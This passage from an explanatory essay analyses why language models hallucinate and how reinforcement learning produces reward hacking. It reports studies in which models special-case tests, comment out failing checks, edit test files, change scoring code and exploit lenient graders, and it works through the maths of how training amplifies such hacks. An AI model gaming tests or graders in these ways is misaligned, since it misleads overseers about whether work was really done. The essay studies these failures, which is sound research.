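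These results support only part of the epistemic account's argument that true answers are as groundless as false ones. The account is right that the model has no grounds for the date it gives for an unseen birthday. For a birthday in the data, the memorising model gives the correct date because the data contained it, and if the data had contained a different date, the model would have given that one. Both answers come from sampling a probability distribution, but only the remembered date depends on a record of the fact. Kallay and Gehrman's claim that such records act only as patterns of words therefore needs separate support, because the invented dates are not evidence of how the model arrived at the remembered ones.

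### How far real data resemble the model

The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors, that samples are independent, and that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the data. Theorem 3 also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination in practice, where these assumptions fail. This is plausible when the data contain falsehoods, since models can repeat them.

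However, some departures from the assumptions would reduce hallucination, because real facts often come with clues. A researcher's surname may suggest a nationality, and a birth year narrows the possible graduation dates. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model might hallucinate less about people who have the same lunch every day, because it could learn their habits. A singleton rate of 20% is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on partly predictable facts.

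The restriction to one answer per question also leaves out much of what people ask chatbots to do. A biography may contain fifty claims, and the theory counts the whole text as one error if any of them is false, so a wrong middle name counts the same as an invented criminal conviction. In other cases, the correct answer depends on something missing from the prompt. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

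### Experiments with repeated facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship on bigram models, which are small enough to control completely and generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 facts sampled from the online film database IMDb. Each fact consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how unevenly the facts were repeated, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each model then generated 10,000 statements in the same form, and they counted any false ones as hallucinations.

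The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. The theory predicts a minimum hallucination rate equal to the singleton rate minus miscalibration. A slope of one half is compatible with this because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly. The exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model and the data, so their results support the predicted direction more than the predicted values.

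They then increased miscalibration on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. They also studied larger transformer models, which they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) on short biographies.

The result resembles the second birthday model. Repetition adds no facts, but it leads the model to assign more probability to facts it has already seen. The result also casts doubt on the routine practice of removing duplicates from training data, which can turn a fact that appears several times into a singleton.

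Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely confirming their theory. The study isn't entirely independent of them, since the published version lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. It also doesn't show how much of the hallucination in a commercial chatbot comes from rare facts. To measure that, researchers would have to count how often each fact appears in the chatbot's training data, in every wording.

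### Errors that rare facts do not explain

The singleton explanation does not easily account for invented academic references. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several websites and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala concluded that inventing references was not statistically necessary for models. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have been fined for submitting invented court cases.

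Kalai and colleagues respond that the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and that models can err for other reasons. For example, a model may be badly suited to representing certain facts. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even if both are built from the same text. This response is reasonable, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of particular failures, because a defender can blame the model instead of the data whenever a model hallucinates about something common. For that to explain the failure, researchers have to show what the model cannot represent.

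Some errors persist however much data a model is trained on. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" using only "out of". Those two words are the same if the sentence begins with "He", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

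In a more recent example, OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive words as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, so the individual letters are not directly available to them. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Its answers therefore seem to have better grounds than V3's.

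OpenAI's preprint lists further causes, including falsehoods in the training data, questions unlike anything in the data, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. This variety makes it hard to treat hallucination as a single symptom. A made-up birthday and a wrong count of the letters in a word are both confident falsehoods, but more data might correct only the birthday.

### Why tests reward guessing

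Developers have reduced hallucination considerably after pretraining. To explain why it persists, Kalai and colleagues turn to how the field scores its models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Most tests have no penalty, so L is 0 and any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. The table gives the expected scores for a model whose best answer has a 20% chance of being right and for one whose best answer has an 80% chance.

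| Penalty L | Answering pays if p exceeds | Expected score at p = 0.2 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every situation. Making up the expansion of an acronym is usually a nuisance, but overestimating how many people a lift can carry is dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and they support the proposal with an experiment on four commercial models. Some human exams already work this way. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know this in advance.

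Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in the summer of 2025 to find out how common unpenalised guessing is. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. On SWE-bench, a model that admits it can't find the fault gets the same score as one that submits a fix that doesn't work.

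The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But an admission of ignorance might get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long but incorrect solutions to mathematical problems as correct.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them the correct answer is often that the question doesn't provide enough information. But developers advertise their models with a few headline scores, and the survey includes several benchmarks that Google and OpenAI have used this way.

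### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first as written, then with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and form of question | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
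| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05. A program that always abstained would score 0, which is higher than either model.

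The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the ordinary questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered many more, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, only about 9% of the additional answers were right. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's "I don't know" is unrelated to how reliable its answers are, though the model may have learned only that certain kinds of question are difficult.

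### Hallucinations as guesses

According to the scoring argument, a hallucination is a guess. A student who can't remember the date of a battle guesses one, because a blank earns nothing, and words it as confidently as the answers he is sure of. We wouldn't conclude from that guess that he knows no history.

The comparison fits pretraining less well. Pretraining scores all the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, rather than awarding a point for one right answer. A model that put all its probability on one wild guess would usually be penalized heavily, so the best response to uncertainty is to spread the probability out. A specific falsehood appears only when someone uses the model to generate text, which requires sampling one of the possibilities.

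The word "guess" suggests that the speaker has some idea that he is guessing. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that patients report without realising they are false, and some people think the term suits language models better. Which word fits depends on whether something inside a model distinguishes its guesses from its other answers. The scoring argument cannot establish that, because a model could learn to answer every question if answering raises its score, even if it had no way of telling its good answers from its bad ones.

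Defenders of the epistemic account can accept much of this, since a guess is a standard example of an answer without justification. But people call some answers guesses to distinguish them from others. If a made-up dissertation title is a guess and the answer "Berlin" is not, then the failures show that models lack justification for some answers. That is a much weaker claim than that they never have any.

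### From benchmarks to the model

The scoring argument is valid as decision theory, but how far it explains the behaviour of actual models is less certain, because benchmark scores normally don't train a model directly. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model and to decide which data and training methods to keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that this amounts to optimising the scores, so developers tend to keep versions that guess. They offer no experiment that tests whether changing the benchmarks changes the models that developers release. Their comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini shows that accuracy favours the model that guesses more, but it doesn't show that o4-mini guesses because its developers pursued accuracy.

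The same kind of grading affects a model more directly if developers use it in reinforcement learning, because the grades are then used to adjust the model's internal numbers. If a correct answer earns a reward and an abstention earns none, training will strengthen guessing even without a leaderboard. DeVilling's human raters, who mark down admissions of ignorance, would have a similar effect. Since companies publish little about the rewards they use, outsiders can seldom tell how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from this kind of training.

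OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than an older model. The release is evidence that benchmarks don't fully determine what developers do.

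## How reinforcement learning produces reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a mistake in the grader can change how the model behaves without anyone noticing.

In one round of training on a coding task, the model might write four programs, and the grader gives each program 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the kinds of program that scored above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely. Suppose three honest attempts fail, and the fourth program passes because it contains the expected answers. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces only the fourth program. If all four had failed, their scores would have been equal, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

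### A worked example

Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and a special-cased program passes 90% of the time. The model starts out special-casing in 2% of its attempts. If training aimed only for the highest score, it would push that 2% towards 100%. But developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

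Here a is a strategy (honest or special-cased), r(a) is its average reward, π₀(a) is the probability that the starting model uses it, and π(a) is the probability that the trained model does. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The best possible result is

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

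where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the whole objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first part is fixed, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The same formula covers human ratings and automatic checks, and only the source of the reward differs, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

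Training multiplies the odds of special-casing, which start at 2 to 98, by exp((0.9 − 0.3)/β). At β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 20, which raises special-casing to 29% of attempts. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 403, and special-casing reaches 89%.

If only the honest programs that pass really solve the task, the results are as follows.

| Model | Special-cases | Passes the tests | Solves the task |
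|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 29% | 47% | 21% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 3% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would think training was going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that, in general, expected reward depends on how many answers the grader accepts, whether those answers are correct or hacks. The grader can therefore accept more answers while a growing share of them are hacks.

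In the example, the two pass rates are fixed, as if the model had to choose a strategy before finding out whether an honest attempt would work. If the model instead practised a single task until it could repeat whichever programs had passed, honest and special-cased passes would earn the same reward and keep their original proportions. Special-casing would then level off at about 6%, however weak the penalty. Real training probably falls between these two cases, because models learn from individual successes but also have to handle tasks they haven't seen.

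The formula does not refer to what the model knows or believes, so it would apply just as well to a program like GenProg, which returned empty lists because the test accepted them. The training account can therefore explain why hacking spreads without any claim about missing justification. Knowledge can still affect the formula's inputs, because a model that understands a task better will pass it honestly more often. At β = 0.2, special-casing would reach only 3% if honest attempts passed 80% of the time, but 65% if they never passed. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that finished models cheat more on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones.

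The hack's starting probability also matters. If π₀(a) is zero, π*(a) is zero too, no matter how much reward the hack would get. Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, but training uses a limited number of samples and can only reinforce programs that appear among them. A hack that turns up once in a million attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand.

### When a proxy is hackable

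Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its probabilities over outputs. If J₁(π) is the expected reward of policy π under the true goal and J₂(π) is its expected reward under the proxy, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

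J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but lowers what the designers care about. π′ could be the starting model in the example above, and π the model trained at β = 0.1.

Skalse and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal.

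However, that safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 on both the proxy and the true goal. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order.

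By this standard, practically every useful grader is hackable, because the definition covers any proxy that could mislead, even if training would never find the policies that make it do so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement too restrictive. It instead counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and says hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. A high correlation does not prevent hacking. In the worked example, passing the tests and solving the task have a correlation of about 0.96 at the start, yet training at β = 0.1 reduces real solutions from 29% to 3%.

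### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the proxy diverges from the goal when training uses a model of people's preferences. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score, the proxy, kept rising.

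They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

d(a − b log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

d(a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and his co-authors chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Training the smaller reward models on more comparisons reduced the damage.

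Part of the gap comes from selection alone. If the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy will on average be only one point above average in true quality. Selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raised the score. But true quality would still rise with the proxy, so this model can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues note that either the noise has a different form or something besides noise is involved.

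In their experiments, the penalty for drifting had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the same kind of curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. All three studies use another model's judgment as the ground truth, so they measure how far two graders diverge and would miss a hack that both graders score highly.

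### What models exploit

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the known cases and sort them into four levels, according to what the model exploits:

- **Features:** the model adds surface qualities that tend to score well, such as length or agreement with the user.
- **Representations:** the model takes a shortcut that the grader can't distinguish from real work, such as a fabricated chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer.
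- **Evaluators:** the model exploits weaknesses in a particular judge, for example with wording that leads an AI grader to approve a poor answer.
- **Environments:** the model changes the tests, logs or tools that produce the score.

GPT-4.1's special-casing is probably reward hacking at the level of representations. METR also found models changing scoring code, which is reward hacking at the level of the environment.

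The survey attributes reward hacking to graders that compress a rich human aim into a simple score, so that very different behaviours can receive the same mark. A valid proof and an invented one may both earn full marks, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Because this is true of any grader, it explains why hacking is possible better than it explains when hacking will happen. Wang and colleagues also hold that more capable models move up the levels and come to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate. But training would also reinforce a phrase that swayed an AI judge by chance, even if the model did not see the judge that way, so separate evidence is needed to show whether models know that they are cheating.

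### Text games with a hidden score

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for reward hacking on tasks the models hadn't been specifically trained on. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text. Five of the nine games have both an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available moves, but not the goal or the scoring rules.

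In one game, a shortcut runs through a hazardous region, and a model loses points for entering that region only when a supervisor is present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they may have been taking the shortest route rather than exploiting the supervisor's absence.

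Boat Race raises a similar doubt. The model is supposed to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth over one tile and earned an observed reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1. GPT-5-mini's loop is therefore a poor example of reward hacking, because it scored poorly on the proxy as well as on the true goal.

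Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the missing instructions caused the failure. When they told another version of the Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this is still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached without being told the goal. But adding one instruction closed more than half the gap, so the lack of that instruction explains much of the failure.

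In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the tile that can shut it down for an object to collect and walked onto it. This resembles a belief that is true by luck, and a grade based only on the score would have counted the move as safe behaviour.

These models had been through commercial training, which usually includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, so their results don't show that gaming arises without reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on four of the games. Before this training, the models scored close to the minimum, with no comparable gap between the observed and hidden rewards. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward in Boat Race and close to 0 points of hidden reward. They had found the back-and-forth loop immediately. Training can reinforce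 only strategies that the model tries, and the researchers report that a full lap never appeared among the samples.

Another game, Island Navigation, shows a different kind of failure, in which the observed reward is exactly what the designers want but the smaller models misread the map. They mistook water for the goal and learned to walk into it. Because every step lost them a point, ending the game early scored better than wandering around.

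### Why some models hack more readily

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly failed attempt to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each kind had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader served as a check. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the models were prompted to look for loopholes. Some apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed tests had missed.

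The group then trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but Qwen did so less readily. EleutherAI suggests this may also explain the slow results with reinforcement learning.

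In the worked example, the starting rate of special-casing can greatly affect the final rate. If the model special-cased in 0.01% of attempts at the start instead of 2%, training at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to only about 4% instead of 89%. The training recipe also matters. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks, and reports that the same starting model can follow very different paths under different recipes.

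Training a model on text about reward hacking can also change how often it reward hacks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one describing it as prone to reward hacking and the other as never doing it. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. They then trained several of Anthropic's models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks with an incentive to cut corners.

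| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series (XL) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model. The second-largest model in the series didn't hack more after training on documents saying that Claude hacks, and the smallest didn't hack less after training on documents saying the opposite. Overwriting the test function, a much more blatant hack, remained very rare. The Haiku model attempted it in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents that described hacking, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training removed that increase, but some weaker effects on subtler behaviour remained.

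Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used far more text on the subject than a model would normally see, and some of their criteria, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, would also flag harmless replies. Even so, the result counts against Broersen's view that a chatbot's stated knowledge and its behaviour are disconnected, because training on documents that contained only descriptions changed what the models did.

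### Cheating on evaluations

Models also find loopholes when researchers test them after training, even though the scores no longer change the models. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, searched records of past evaluations for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

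On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, o4-mini had to fix a fault that made a check in the code fail. It commented out the check, so the program skipped it. On a security benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding. It overwhelmed the server with random data instead.

Successful cheating was uncommon. Hamin and Edelman report grader gaming in at least 0.2% of the records for SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% of those for the security benchmark. CAISI found failed attempts much more often. Several models edited the tests for SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. Rates of successful cheating therefore depend on how secure the grader is as well as on what the model tries. The Decoder later reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs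 with five newer models, though that count includes attempts to get around the rules.

NIST judges these cases by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. That makes sense for deciding whether a score is valid, but a count of cheating doesn't show how often models knew what the task required.

### How often graders are wrong

The worked example assumes that special-casing has a large advantage over honest work. Errors in the tests can create or widen such an advantage. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't. In another 18.8%, they checked for features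 that the description never mentioned.

In one of these problems, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct program that gives the function a different name fails. In another, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the set was invalid, so even experts who examine the tests disagree about how many are faulty.

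OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Reviews by AI agents under human supervision identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and software engineers identified 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. In some tasks, the main problem was that the tests were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers put 9.4% of tasks in this category, and the agent-assisted reviews put 4.1% there.

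OpenAI also gives a top pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done this without cheating, by guessing what the tests required, benefiting from lenient tests or remembering the original solution. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests require but the task description doesn't. That information seems to have come from the software's release notes.

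Either kind of error could encourage hacking in training, because lenient tests raise the reward for programs that don't work and strict tests lower it for programs that do. If faulty tests cut the honest pass rate in the worked example from 30% to 20%, special-casing would rise from 29% to 40% at β = 0.2. Both audits examined only benchmarks, so the graders that companies use in training may contain more or fewer errors. The audits do show that careful review can miss errors, since three experts had independently checked each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified.

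### When a guess is a reward hack

A confident guess can meet the formal definition of reward hacking. Designers may want a model to answer when it has good grounds and otherwise admit that it doesn't know, while the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On the SimpleQA questions discussed earlier, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but scored lower when each wrong answer lost a point. If that score represents what the designers want, the results from these two models are enough to show that accuracy is a hackable proxy for it.

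The optimisation works as it does in the programming example. Suppose a model abstains on half of its hard questions and has a 20% chance of being right when it guesses. Guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training at β = 0.1 would raise the share of guesses from 50% to 88%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes confident fabrication as reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues include hallucination in their survey.

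However, a special-cased program earns its reward on the same attempt that fails the user, whereas a false answer earns nothing from an accurate grader. Training reinforces the habit of guessing because some other guesses are right, so the habit is a hack even though the individual hallucination isn't. A false answer is itself a hack only if the grader mistakes it for a correct one, as when a human rater rewards a convincing invention.

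Hallucinations that come from pretraining alone fit the description of reward hacking even less well, because no grader has rewarded a pretrained model for making up a stranger's birthday. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate a model's inability to answer from its incentive to fabricate by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model may be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would be different. The study also examines whether fabrication changes with post-training and prompt wording, as it should if it is a way of earning reward.

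A model can also hack a reward by saying too little. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which the reward depended only on how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned the full reward but were almost never correct. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models trained with poorly designed confidence rewards hacked them by abstaining more often. The abstentions contained no false statements, but the grader counted them as wrong answers and rewarded low confidence in them.

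## Whether models can tell what they know from what they are guessing

If language models have a usable internal signal of when they lack knowledge, a hallucination is partly a failure to use that signal, and different training or grading might get models to use it. Without such a signal, nothing inside a model would separate what it knows from what it makes up, which would considerably strengthen the case that models lack justified knowledge.

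### Asking a model how sure it is

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters can tell what they know from what they are guessing. They began with multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its confidence in each option. The largest models were well calibrated as long as they could see the lettered options before choosing, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

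For open questions, the researchers had a model answer and then asked it whether the answer was true. The probability it gave to "true", which they call P(True), tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, word problems and programming. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 therefore raised accuracy. The task was harder because models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but showing them several of their other attempts first helped.

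P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an existing answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its success before answering, by training an extra output to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. If a model gets four out of ten attempts at a question right, the correct P(IK) is 0.4. A predictor trained only on trivia could still partly separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't in mathematics, story completion and code, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks.

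A high P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might mean only that the question is easy in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows, but much of it may reflect how easy the question is.

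P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that addressed the question, and it responded appropriately to good and bad hints for mathematical problems. The predictor had been trained only on questions without documents or hints. This result matters more to a debate about justification than the calibration results do, because the estimate rose when the model received better grounds for an answer.

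Asking a model whether it knows something is less dependable. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the type of coal that is brown and fibrous, but answered that it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. On another question, it answered that it didn't know when given the question alone, but produced a detailed, made-up answer when "Do you know the answer?" came first. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model's report can understate or overstate what it knows.

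### Agreement among repeated answers

When a chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, anyone could have taken the disagreement as a warning without knowing the real title. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2024 for detecting confabulations, turns such disagreement into a number. The method is to ask a question many times, group the answers by meaning and calculate

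H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. With natural logarithms, a split of seven, two and one gives about 0.80, and ten different answers give about 2.30.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grouping to test calibration, taking the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

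Pretraining scores tokens rather than meanings, so it isn't obvious why a model's confidence in its answers should match its accuracy. The proposed explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about rescaling a model's probabilities. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its cross-entropy by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. But to make that adjustment, the network must have some estimate, before it produces the first word, of how likely it is to give that answer.

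Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model has this kind of calibration exactly when no such improvement remains. Other steps in their explanation rest on proofs of weaker claims and on experiments. Their theory predicts that calibration can fail when a model cannot predict its answer in advance, and it did fail when base models reasoned step by step before answering.

The theory requires the model to estimate what it will say, but not to know which answer is correct. Its confidence matches its accuracy only because training has fitted its probabilities to text in which the correct answer usually follows the question. If the training text repeated a falsehood often enough, the model would consistently give the same wrong answer, and semantic entropy would not detect the error.

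A model's repeated answers to a question can also disagree even when it can answer correctly. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten base models 200 questions about recurring events, collecting 150 answers to each question. They kept only cases in which a model had given several correct answers. An embedding program converted each answer into a point, placing similar meanings close together, and the wrong answers were more scattered than the right ones. Ricco and colleagues conclude that many hallucinations come from unstable retrieval of facts the model has, rather than from missing facts.

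That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A model that guessed at random among three likely winners of a competition would name the right one about a third of the time. Some of the difference in scatter is also unsurprising, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. The researchers could use labels for 30 to 50 answers to classify the rest accurately, but those labels came from outside the model being tested. The experiment shows that the pattern exists, but not that a model can use it.

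### What post-training does to the signal

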